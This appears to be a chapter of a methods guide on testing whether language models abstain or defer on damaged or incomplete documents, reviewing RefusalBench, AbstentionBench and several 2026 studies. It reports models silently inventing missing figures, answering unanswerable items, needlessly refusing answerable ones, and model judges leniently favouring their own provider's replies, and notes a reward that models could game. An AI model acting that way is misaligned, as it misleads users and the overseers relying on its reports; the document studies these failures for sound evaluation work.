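A single missing part may be harder to notice than a missing file. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested ten models on pictures of familiar objects that lacked one expected part, such as an aeroplane without its horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The models tended to report the part as present. One model used a tool to crop the picture, and the crop plainly showed no stabiliser, but the model concluded that cropping had removed it. The correct answer in this test is that the part is absent, so the test does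 not measure abstention, and with only ten models it is a case study. Still, the results suggest that testers should delete things that readers expect to find, such as an invoice's payment term.

### Setting severity by its effect on the answer

Testers often control severity with a noise parameter, such as the share of characters to change or the width of a blur. This parameter sets the amount of damage, but it doesn't determine whether the answer survives. Suppose the answer is the total on an invoice, each total has six digits, as in €1,480.00, and a program changes each character with a probability of 2%. The chance that all six digits survive is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. At 10% the page looks much worse, but the chance is still 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A tester who labelled every 2% item answerable and every 10% item unanswerable would therefore mislabel about 11% of the first group and 53% of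 the second.

Li and colleagues' test with damaged images shows a related problem. They identified the regions of each image with the most important edges, then blurred, pixelated or warped roughly 30%, 50% or 80% of those regions. Across the 14 models they tested, scores did not rise or fall steadily as the damage increased, and Li and colleagues conclude that nominal severity alone does not determine performance. This is probably partly because they kept only items that reviewers judged unanswerable. Even light damage had already obscured something needed to answer the question, so damaging more of the image made little further difference. Because the test has no answerable items, a model that objected to every input would also get full marks for detecting errors.

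RefusalBench designs its severity levels around whether the question can still be answered. A low-intensity change must leave the answer recoverable, and the model should answer. After a medium- or high-intensity change, the model should refuse. For missing information, a low-intensity change removes a car's colour when the question is about its top speed. A medium one replaces a price with "an undisclosed sum" when the question asks for the price. A high one pairs a question about Brazil's exports with a passage about Renaissance art.

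Severity in this sense depends on the question as well as the passage. In one low-intensity contradiction, a passage gives a lake's area as about 100 km² and then as 98 km², but the question is only whether the lake is larger than 90 km².

A high-intensity item can be easier than a milder one. A passage about Renaissance art is obviously useless for a question about exports, but a single missing price is easy to overlook. On RefusalBench-NQ, the models refused more often as intensity rose, and the refusal rate increased by an average of 47 percentage points between low and medium. Only the low-intensity items are answerable, so refusals should rise with intensity, but the same pattern could appear if the models were reacting to how strange the text looked.

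It seems better to record the visible damage separately from the label and to include items with both labels at each amount of damage. The noise parameter is still a useful record of the damage, and a tester who keeps it can later check whether a model's abstentions vary with the damage or with the answer.

### Filling the four cells

One invoice can supply all four cells. Suppose it states a total of €1,480.00 and has no line items from which to recalculate that total. The intact page is the clean, answerable version. For the clean, unanswerable version, the tester deletes the line with the total and closes the gap so the page looks normal. For the noisy, answerable version, a program adds 20 typing errors, none in the total. The noisy, unanswerable version keeps 19 of those errors and puts the other one in the total, replacing the 8 with an "i".

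The two noisy pages contain the same number of errors, so a model can't tell them apart by counting. All four versions use the same question. For the clean, unanswerable version, testers could instead ask about something the intact page never mentioned, such as a delivery date, but then the question's wording would change along with its answerability. Testers can reasonably include both kinds of unanswerable item if they report the results separately.

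RefusalBench covers only part of this design. It requires every altered passage to be grammatical and reasonably natural, so its items contain contradictions and gaps but little of the surface damage that scanning or typing produces. About a third of the items in each set are answerable. To adapt RefusalBench for messy documents, a tester could add the same number of typing errors to the answerable and unanswerable items, as long as the errors avoid the words the answer depends on.

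### How RefusalBench writes and checks its items

Muhamed and colleagues sort the reasons for refusing into six categories. Ambiguity means a question or passage has several plausible readings. Contradiction means the passage contains facts that can't all be true, and missing information means it lacks the needed fact. A false-premise question assumes something untrue, for example by asking where a living person is buried. The last two categories are questions at the wrong level of detail, such as one about a national average when the passage covers one street, and questions that ask for an opinion or a prediction. Only contradiction, missing information and some ambiguity items involve damage to the passage, so these matter most for corrupted documents.

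The catalogue holds 176 instructions for altering a question or passage, about ten for each combination of category and intensity. Experts wrote the logical conditions for each instruction, and three models then wrote examples. The researchers kept only the examples on which all three models agreed, and a human expert checked the results.

Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro did the rewriting. Each received a question, its passage and the original answer, and applied one instruction. All four models then checked every altered item, including their own, against seven criteria, including whether the rewriter had followed the instruction, the item had reached the right intensity, and a good system would respond as intended. An item entered the set only if all four approved it. After sampling, RefusalBench-NQ had 1,600 items and RefusalBench-GaRAGe had 1,506. The whole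 project, including the evaluation of more than 30 models, cost less than $10,000.

Muhamed and colleagues justify the unanimous vote partly by citing self-evaluation bias. They report that on RefusalBench-NQ, models passed an average of 91.0% of their own items and 82.1% of other models' items. However, their matrix of pass rates gives those averages for RefusalBench-GaRAGe, and gives 97.2% and 93.7% for RefusalBench-NQ, a much smaller gap.

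Favouritism may explain little of the gap on RefusalBench-GaRAGe. The table shows how often each model, as checker, passed the items that each model had written.

| Writer | Checked by Claude 4 Sonnet | Checked by DeepSeek-R1 | Checked by GPT-4o | Checked by Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75.7% | 94.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.5% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o | 48.7% | 78.9% | 90.7% | 99.6% |
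| Nova Pro | 38.0% | 65.2% | 83.7% | 99.0% |

All four checkers rank the writers in the same order, except that Nova Pro has a tie at the top, and none ranks its own items higher than the others do. Nova Pro was the weakest writer and the most lenient checker, so it approved far more of its own items than the other checkers did. Claude 4 Sonnet was a good writer but the strictest checker, so it approved fewer of its own items than the others did. Requiring a unanimous vote is still sensible, but Nova Pro's approval added almost nothing, and Claude 4 Sonnet's vote decided most cases. Anyone who copies the method should first look at a writer-by-checker matrix like this one and replace any checker that approves everything.

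The checkers also saw the intended label and the writer's explanation before they judged an item, which makes agreement easier. A stricter check would withhold both, ask the checkers for an answer, and have a person review any item where the answer did not match the label.

In a final audit, one expert in computational linguistics reviewed 180 items from each set, ten for every combination of category and intensity. The expert passed 93.1% of the RefusalBench-NQ sample and 88.3% of the RefusalBench-GaRAGe sample. The ambiguity category had the lowest pass rates, at 88.3% and 83.3%. These are decent rates, but the expert knew the intended labels, and four models had already unanimously approved every item in the sample. The expert still rejected about 7% of the items in the first sample and 12% in the second. The share of wrong labels could be lower, because some rejected items may have had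 the right label and failed for another reason, such as clumsy wording.

A few of the published examples look wrong. One high-intensity ambiguity item asks who manned the boats and gives the passage "The old man the boats." The sentence is awkward, but its only grammatical reading is that old people man the boats. Another item asks what the dog did, given "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away," and the answer is that it ran away. A patient reader can answer both questions, but a model loses marks for doing so.

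The low-intensity false premises have a different fault, which is that their labels conflict with the test prompt. One item has a question about the CEO of "InnoTech, the Google subsidiary" and a passage that names the CEO but doesn't mention Google. This item is labelled answerable, but the test prompt defines a false premise as an assumption that the passage contradicts or does not support, so a model that applied the definition literally would refuse. Items of this kind make up 177 of the 450 answerable items in RefusalBench-GaRAGe, enough to inflate the over-abstention rate noticeably.

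Human review can remove far more than this. In MMPCBench, each item needed approval from the two models that had not written it, which cut 12,000 candidates to 4,832. Graduate students then reviewed all the remaining items, two to an item with a third to settle disagreements, and the final set had 3,146, a further drop of 35%. Some of that drop may come from trimming, since three subcategories have exactly 300 items. Still, testers should have people read every item if they can.

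### Results by category

Muhamed and colleagues told each model either to answer or to refuse with a code for the reason. They counted a refusal as correct only if the code matched the category. The table reports refusal and code choice separately for unanswerable items, averaged over nine leading models.

| Category | One passage: answered anyway | One passage: gave expected reason | Ten passages: answered anyway | Ten passages: gave expected reason |
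|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50.1% | 31.4% | 32.4% | 37.9% |
| Contradiction | 12.3% | 82.7% | 44.2% | 42.2% |
| Missing information | 11.5% | 88.1% | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| False premise | 4.3% | 53.2% | 11.9% | 53.3% |
| Wrong level of detail | 5.7% | 7.6% | 52.8% | 2.7% |
| Opinion or prediction | 9.5% | 49.5% | 33.3% | 26.1% |

Muhamed and colleagues describe questions at the wrong level of detail as nearly unsolvable, but models given one passage abstained on about 94% of them. The models usually gave missing information as the reason, which is often a fair description of the problem. For example, one item asks for the amino acid sequence of a protein in lions, but the only information in the passage is that the lion is a large mammal. In a test of abstention, declining to answer such a question matters more than the reason given.

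The missing-information result should worry a bookkeeper. The models answered 11.5% of these items with one passage and 56.9% with ten. Some of the increase could come from items where another passage still contained the answer, because the rewriters found it hard to remove a fact from several passages at once. But the expert rejected only 13.3% of the missing-information items sampled from the ten-passage set. Unless the audit of 30 items was badly wrong, most of the increase reflects a real weakness in handling long files.

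Muhamed and colleagues ran these experiments in June and July 2025 on nine models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 4 Opus and DeepSeek-R1. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The differences between categories are probably more stable than the percentages themselves, but only a new run could confirm that.

### How many items the test needs

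RefusalBench-NQ has 1,600 items built from only 100 source questions, about 16 from each. How well a model handles a topic or passage affects its results on every variant of that question, so the variants carry less information than 16 unrelated items would.

The design effect measures the loss. Suppose there are *k* sources with *m* variants each, every item's score has variance σ², and any two variants of the same source have correlation ρ. The total score for one source then has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². Adding up the *k* sources and dividing by the square of the number of items gives the variance of the average score:

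Var = (σ² / *km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

The first factor is what *km* independent items would give, and the bracket is the design effect. With 16 variants and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4, so RefusalBench-NQ gives as much information as about 400 independent items. The correlation is an assumption. At 0.05 the equivalent would be about 914 items, and at 0.5 about 188.

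Adding variants soon helps very little. With 100 sources and a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent number cannot exceed 100 / 0.2 = 500, however many variants there are. Adding sources works much better, as the table shows for a fixed total of 1,600 items.

| Sources | Variants per source | Design effect | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 200 | 8 | 2.4 | 667 |
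| 400 | 4 | 1.6 | 1,000 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,600 |

The clustering also widens the error margins on published scores. Claude 4 Sonnet refused with the right reason on 73.0% of the 1,064 unanswerable items in RefusalBench-NQ. If the items were independent, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points. Muhamed and colleagues report 1.7 from a bootstrap, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the results, but they do not state whether they drew single items or whole source questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between variants of the same question, the standard error would be about 2.3 points. A tester should draw whole source questions, each with all its variants, so that the bootstrap accounts for the correlation without anyone having to guess it.

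Clustering also weakens one of the arguments for RefusalBench (Muhamed et al.). The paper recommends generating fresh items for every evaluation, so that models can't benefit from having memorised old ones. It proves that with *n* fresh items the chance of an error larger than ε in any one round is at most 2exp(−2*n*ε²). For a fixed set, the bound gets worse as the old items drift away from what the test should measure, and eventually becomes useless. The proof assumes that the fresh items are independent, which new variants of the same 100 questions are not. For an error of five points, the bound is below 0.1% with 1,600 independent items but about 27% with 400. Fresh variants still guard against memorised wording, but the tester should renew the source questions as well.

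The tester can calculate the size of a new set from the precision required. Estimating a rate near 50% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 independent items. If every source supplies one item for each of the four cells, the over-abstention rate is measured on two answerable items per source, and a correlation of 0.2 between them gives a design effect of 1.2. The tester then needs 462 answerable items, which means 231 sources and 924 items in total. The same numbers apply to abstention recall.

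Measuring each family separately takes many more sources. If the tester divides those 231 sources among the seven families, each family has 33 noisy, answerable items, and its rate is uncertain by about 17 points either way. Reducing that margin to ten points takes about 97 sources per family, or 679 in total if each source is used for only one family. Reusing sources across families reduces the number of documents needed, and it doesn't widen any family's margin as long as each source appears only once in each of that family's cells. Most firms should find it easier to collect a few hundred clean invoices than to check thousands of damaged ones.

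## Prompting the model and judging its replies

The way the tester prompts the model and decides whether each reply is an abstention can change the result considerably. A model that invents a digit for the blotted invoice under one prompt may point out the blot under another. Judges may also disagree about whether a reply such as "probably €1,480.00, but please check" is an answer or an abstention.

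### Offering the model a way to decline

A prompt can list "cannot be determined" among the permitted replies, or it can leave the model to say in its own words that it can't answer. A listed option is easier to grade because a program can search for the exact words. But the model can also infer from it that some items have no answer, which it couldn't infer from a bookkeeper's ordinary question.

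Recent models sometimes answer a question they should abstain from, even when the prompt lists abstention as an option. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, removed the description of the patient, and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." The prompt told the models to choose that option if it was the most appropriate. Claude Opus 4.8 still picked a medical answer 20 times, GPT-5.5 17 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash 15 times and Grok 4.3 ten times. Afrasyab regards these as near best-case results because the prompt hinted at abstention. On a second set of exam questions, the models picked a medical answer 86% to 92% of the time, but those questions were short and a model could answer them without the description, so the label marking abstention as correct was wrong.

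Every item is worth running twice, once with the option to abstain and once without. The two prompts should differ only in one sentence, such as "If the document does not settle the question, reply CANNOT DETERMINE." Suppose a tester does this for three imaginary models on 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable noisy items. The table shows how many times each model abstains.

| Model | Unanswerable, no option | Unanswerable, with option | Answerable, no option | Answerable, with option |
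|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 85 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 30 | 85 | 2 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 2 | 3 |

Without the option, the three models look the same. Model A can apparently distinguish unreadable totals from readable ones but rarely flags them without the option, so adding one sentence to the working prompt would fix most of the problem. Model B uses the option on many pages that look damaged but are still readable. Model C answers most of the unanswerable items even with the option, so it probably needs more than a change of prompt. The tester should run both versions of the prompt a few times before interpreting a small difference. If the option is part of a multiple-choice list, the tester should also vary its position, because MedGemma's abstentions on black images depended entirely on where the option appeared.

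A system prompt, which gives a model standing instructions before the user's question, can also permit abstention. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets totalling more than 35,000 questions. They ran 20 models on questions with missing details, false premises, unknown answers and other reasons to abstain. A system prompt describing such situations raised abstention recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant rise in unwarranted abstentions as a share of all abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it fixes the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

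A system prompt can also reveal too much about the test. If it tells the model to watch for blotted digits, the model will probably do better on blotted digits than on missing pages, and the result will be a poor measure of how it handles damage that nobody thought to list. General wording is safer, and the main result should come from the prompt the firm intends to use.

### How long the model reasons

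Reasoning models write out their working, often at length, before they give a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how training for this affects abstention by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were trained from. They report that abstention dropped by 24% on average.

| Ordinary model | Reasoning model built from it | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
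|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | s1.1 | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

The drops are 20 and 28 percentage points, so the 24% is evidently their average in points. Relative to each model's starting score, the drops were larger, at about 30% and 39%. Two pairs of models are limited evidence, though, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66%, close to the 69% of the non-reasoning model GPT-4o. All of these models are also old now.

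The AbstentionBench questions most like a damaged document are those whose context lacks a needed detail. AbstentionBench created some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. Reasoning models often invented the missing facts and solved the problem anyway. AbstentionBench also tested the Tülu 3 models at successive stages of training. Training improved abstention for most kinds of question but reduced it for those with missing context.

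The amount of reasoning a model does also affects the results. When Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 512, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention recall stayed level on one dataset and fell on another. Changing o1's reasoning effort had mixed effects, as did step-by-step prompting in OMD-Bench. Testers therefore need to fix and report the reasoning setting, and preferably test at least two.

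The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. A test of what users receive should score only the final reply, but the tester should keep the reasoning where it is available, because it can show whether a model failed to detect a blot on an invoice or detected it and guessed anyway. Not every doubt in the reasoning should count as an abstention, since some reasoning models routinely express doubt on easy problems.

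Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tried to fix the problem through training. They first ran an exploratory study in which the 83 people who passed an attention check took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although they needed no more than about the first quarter of their working to identify the missing information. Across six pairs of models, the reasoning versions also had a wider gap between answering and abstaining than the ordinary versions, which supports the AbstentionBench finding with more model families.

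Their training method generates several replies to a question, scores each one, and adjusts the model towards the replies with higher scores. The score is

r = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 if the model answered or abstained correctly and 0 otherwise, *n* is the number of sentences in the working, and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. Suppose a model first mentions missing information in sentence 10 and abstains correctly after 40 sentences. Its score is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it abstains correctly after 12 sentences instead, its score is about 0.92. A model could raise its score by delaying the first mention until the end. Tsvilodub and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the working generally became shorter while the first mention stayed in about the same place or came earlier.

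They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the gain in abstention performance as 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points, and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter. A simpler length penalty shortened the reasoning much more but lowered accuracy by nine points.

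A reward for correct outcomes alone also improved abstention and lowered accuracy by only two points, so the clearest benefit of the extra term is shorter reasoning. The training questions came from the same two collections as the test questions, about 60% of them were unanswerable, and the prompt already warned that information might be missing. The same Qwen model judged replies during training and in the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge accepts. It is still unknown whether the training would help with a blotted invoice.

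Another approach interrupts the model's reasoning without changing the model. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a program that looks for 102 phrases of doubt, such as "impossible to determine", and stops the model when they become too frequent. The program needs only answerable questions to set its limit. With 99 of them, for example, it could record the highest frequency of doubt in the model's reasoning on each question and use the 95th lowest value as the limit. It would then wrongly stop the model on at most 5% of new answerable questions, provided they resembled the first 99. For messy documents, those 99 should include questions about misspelled but legible pages, because the model's remarks about the spelling could otherwise trigger a stop.

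### Stating what a mistake costs

Whether to pass a doubtful invoice to a clerk depends partly on how bad a wrong payment would be. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested whether models consider how bad a mistake would be when making this kind of decision. The main tasks were to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer.

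The test has two turns. In the first, the model reads a case and makes a prediction. It usually also receives a hint about how predictable the case is, for instance that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second turn, the model sees its own prediction and either implements it or escalates the case to a person.

Suppose an escalation counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong action as a loss of *R*. If the model is right with probability *p*, acting has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*R*, so the model should escalate whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*R*. If a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, the model should escalate when *p* is below 75%.

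Without a stated cost, the eight models differed widely in when they escalated. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two models the estimate was above 100%, meaning that, according to the fitted line, they would escalate more than half of the cases even when their predictions were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the level. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the comparisons.

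The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, gave them more room to reason, or did both. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

| Model | Neither | Stated cost | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

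More reasoning appears to help here, although it reduced abstention in AbstentionBench. The results can both be right because the tasks differ. These prompts gave the model a probability and a cost, whereas in AbstentionBench it had to notice for itself that something was missing.

Fine-tuning gave the best results. After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the cheaper choice almost every time, even on films, which it had not been trained on. But the examples taught it to copy the accuracy from the hint. Without the hint, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the cheaper choice about 84% of the time overall. When a mistake cost four times as much as an escalation, that rate fell to between 48% and 68%. A damaged invoice comes with no hint, so the results without the hint are more relevant to a bookkeeper.

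The two-turn method is easy to adapt to invoices. The model first reads the total, then decides whether to pay or send the invoice to a clerk for review. If a digit is fully blotted, a guess is right one time in ten, so sending the invoice to the clerk is cheaper whenever a wrong payment costs more than about 1.1 times as much as the review. If a half-legible digit has an 80% chance of being an 8, paying is cheaper unless a mistake costs more than five times as much as the review. Stating the costs therefore lets the tester score some disputed items that have no clear label.

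The tester also learns whether the model's reading would have been right in the cases it escalated. But because the first turn requires a prediction, the method can't show whether the model would have abstained unprompted. The model may also be more likely to defend a figure once it has given one.

### Asking for more or handing the case over

If a scanner blurred the invoice, the model should ask for a new scan. If the paper itself has a blot, a new scan won't help, and the model should say that someone needs to call the supplier. A yes-or-no abstention label doesn't distinguish between these two replies.

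Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested asking and deferring as separate choices, using 50 artificial patient records. They presented each record four times, with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its evidence revealed, which gave 200 cases. The model could decide on a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or defer to a clinician. It wasn't told how much evidence was hidden. If it asked, it chose from a list of the hidden facts, received the true value from the record, and then had to decide or defer.

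At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 cases. When all the evidence was available, Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time. Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more information half the time, although there was nothing left to reveal, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers turned off reasoning for the GPT model and left the others on their providers' settings, which may explain some of the differences.

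Receiving a fact it had requested, rather than a random hidden fact, may have made Qwen more likely to make a diagnosis, but it did not make its diagnoses more reliable. Qwen made a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after a requested fact and 57.1% of the time after a random one, a statistically borderline difference. Of the diagnoses it made, 64.8% were correct after a requested fact and 66.7% after a random one.

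Yang and Wu also gave Qwen the same 200 cases with only two choices, to decide or abstain. The counts below are calculated from the totals and percentages they report.

| Final outcome | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the third choice, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. Yang and Wu report that it "rescued" 14 of the 32 wrong diagnoses, meaning that Qwen either got them right or deferred. Going by their other counts, only one of the 14 became correct and the other 13 became deferrals.

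Some of the loss probably comes from the test's design. When Qwen asked for more information and none was left to reveal, the case ended without a diagnosis. That happened in 25 cases, and total diagnoses fell by 29. A fairer version would reply "no further information is available" and let the model choose again. The records also don't label the best action, so the test can't show which model asked or deferred at the right times.

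In a test with scanned invoices, the tester should have a sharper scan available for only some of the unanswerable items, and can label each item accordingly. A model does well if it asks for a sharper scan, uses it when it arrives, and defers when it learns that no better copy exists. Requests on answerable items are worth counting separately, because each one takes up someone's time even if the final answer is right.

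### Coding the replies

Free-text replies don't divide neatly into answers and abstentions, so it is more useful to code what each reply does and decide afterwards which codes count as abstention. In the table, the question is always how much the firm owes. The misspelled invoice has a legible total of €1,480.00, and the total on the blotted one reads "€1,4?0.00".

| Code | Invoice | Example reply | Treatment |
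|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | Misspelled | "You owe €1,480.00." | Answer |
| Disclosed repair | Misspelled | "There are several typing errors, but the total is €1,480.00." | Answer |
| Silent repair | Blotted | "You owe €1,480.00." | Answer |
| Hedged answer | Blotted | "You probably owe €1,480.00, but one digit is hard to read." | Borderline |
| Vaguer answer | Blotted | "You owe between €1,400 and €1,490." | Borderline |
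| Partial abstention | Blotted | "I can't tell what the total is. My best guess is €1,480.00." | Borderline |
| Full abstention | Blotted | "One digit is unreadable, so I can't say what you owe." | Abstention |
| Clarifying question | Blotted | "Could you send a sharper scan?" | Abstention |
| Deferral | Blotted | "I have sent this invoice to a clerk to check the total." | Deferral |
| Unexplained refusal | Either | "I can't help with that." | Report separately |
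| No reply | Either | An empty reply or a connection error | Run again |

Silent repair is the most dangerous of these, because the reader has no warning that the model filled a gap. The code applies only when the reply supplies something that the damaged input no longer determines. Correcting "amuont" without comment is harmless and counts as a plain answer. The two kinds of reply can be identical, so the coder has to check the damaged input to tell them apart.

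A vaguer answer may be the best reply to the blotted invoice, because it gives everything the page still supports. On the misspelled invoice, the same reply leaves out a total the model could have read. The coder also needs to check the range, because "about €1,500" sounds cautious but goes beyond what the page shows.

Hedges are informative only if the model uses them selectively. Some models add "please verify this figure" to nearly every reply, and readers soon learn to ignore it. Comparing how often a model hedges on answerable and unanswerable items shows whether its hedges are informative.

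The coding of borderline replies can change a result considerably. Suppose that for 100 blotted invoices a model abstains fully on 40, hedges on 35 and silently repairs 25. Its abstention recall is 40% if hedges count as answers and 75% if they count as abstentions. It makes sense to report both figures, and to note if the choice changes which model scores higher.

AbstentionBench uses the broader definition. It instructs its judge, a small Llama model, to count a reply as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty, covers several readings, or points out a problem with the question. A hedged total would probably count, and so might a disclosed repair that remarks on the misspellings. The judge also receives the label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If it relies on the label in doubtful cases, the models will seem better at abstaining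 than they are. A judge should receive the question, the damaged input and the reply, but not the label.

Some replies to truncated messages are hard to judge. In one of Afrasyab's cases, the message stopped partway through a question about taking a small amount of cocaine. Gemini 3.5 Flash said the question seemed cut off, guessed the rest, and firmly advised against taking the drug. This is a disclosed repair of an input that may not have been answerable. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, failed the reply, but Afrasyab notes that a clinician might accept it. In another case, a message about blood fats ended at "I'd like", before the user had asked for anything. Grok 4.3 interpreted the results and gave recommendations without mentioning that the request was missing. The coding scheme puts the two replies in different categories, but a pass-or-fail mark gives them the same result.

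### How model judges go wrong

Most large tests use a language model as the judge, but Afrasyab's July 2026 study gives reason to be cautious about relying on one. The study used the first 50 conversations from a section of HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, with the second half of the user's last message deleted. Four models each replied to all 50 conversations and then judged all 200 replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed appropriate uncertainty or asked a clarifying question.

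Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them or how the model judges had rated them. By majority vote, they found 27 appropriate and 23 inappropriate. The table shows where each model judge's ratings differed from the majority verdict.

| Judge | Passed, out of 23 inappropriate replies | Failed, out of 27 appropriate replies |
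|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 4 |

All four judges were much more likely to pass a bad reply than to fail a good one, so a test that relied on any one of them would have made the models look safer than the consensus did.

The consensus is an unreliable standard, however. Afrasyab agreed with one clinician on 47 of the 50 replies, so those two largely determined the majority. That clinician passed 52% of the replies and the other passed 70%. Compared with the more lenient clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too generous. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may have held different but defensible policies: one wanted the model to ask before giving advice, and the other accepted conditional advice that admits the uncertainty. If so, adding annotators would not resolve the disagreement, and the tester would have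 to choose a policy and state it in the instructions.

Some of the prompts were also flawed. The 50 replies came from 33 different truncated messages, and Afrasyab's own audit found that 14 of these were still answerable and seven were writing or administrative tasks. A confident reply to one of those may have been appropriate. But these items do not seem to explain the judges' leniency, because the judges' average pass rate was 21 points above the consensus across all 50 replies and 29 points above it on the 28 replies to clinical questions that had lost something important.

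A model may also pass its own replies more readily than other judges do. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges passed an average of 70% of them. GPT-5.5 was lenient with every model, and allowing for this reduces the gap to about 11 points. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge, and third when all four judges were used. Across the whole panel, Afrasyab found that judges tended to favour their own provider's model (p = 0.04). This was the lowest p-value the test could give, because there are only 24 ways to pair four judges with four models, and the evidence is still modest.

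Using several judges did not solve the problem. The four judges unanimously passed 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those. The panel's verdicts matched that clinician's more closely when a pass required all four judges rather than two. Grok's verdicts alone matched about as well as the unanimous panel's. With so few replies, none of these differences is reliable.

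### Validating a judge on a human-labelled sample

Before using a judge, the tester needs a sample of replies that people have coded. Two readers should code each reply independently, without knowing the model, the item's label or the judge's verdict. The sample should cover every model in the comparison and all four cells of the design. It should also include plenty of borderline replies, because even a poor judge can classify obvious answers and obvious abstentions correctly.

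Kirichenko and colleagues coded 300 replies as full, partial or no abstention and resolved every disagreement through discussion. They used half of the sample to improve the judge and kept the other half for the final check. This split matters because a judge's instructions can overfit the examples used to write them. The three judges they compared had almost the same accuracy but made different mistakes.

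| Judge | Accuracy | Share of its "abstention" verdicts that were right | Share of real abstentions it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

A tester should therefore report two rates for the judge instead of one accuracy figure: the share of real abstentions it recognises and the share of other replies it mistakes for abstentions. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the first is 83%, and the other figures imply that the second was about 9%. If a model abstains on 80% of unanswerable items, this judge will report about 68%. If a model abstains on 20%, the judge will report about 24%. The true difference of 60 points between the two models therefore shrinks to about 44.

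The tester can correct for this. If the judge reports a rate *m*, the estimated true rate is

(*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

A reported 60% becomes (0.60 − 0.09) / (0.83 − 0.09), or about 69%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on the sample as on the full test. If the judge is more lenient with one model, that model needs its own values of *s* and *f*. The tester should also calculate them separately for answerable and unanswerable items, because remarks about typing errors may confuse the judge in only one group. If the sample deliberately includes extra borderline replies, the tester should reweight it to match their real proportions before calculating *s* and *f*.

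Fifty replies are too few to estimate the judge's error rates. Grok passed ten of 23 inappropriate replies, or 43%, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 63%, even before allowing for replies that share a prompt. About 100 real abstentions and 100 other replies would be enough to estimate each error rate to within roughly ten percentage points. Estimating the rates separately for each model or corruption family would take samples of that size for each one. When that is too much work, people can read all the borderline replies themselves and use the judge only to separate plain answers from full abstentions.

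## Metrics that separate warranted deferral from needless refusal

Labeling each item as answerable or unanswerable and coding each reply gives five counts: right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on answerable items, and answers and abstentions on unanswerable items. The usual metrics are ratios of these counts, and each omits some of the information in them.

Suppose two models read the same 1,000 invoices and are asked how much the firm owes on each. A careful reader could determine the amount for 600 of the invoices but not for the other 400. For now, deferrals count as abstentions.

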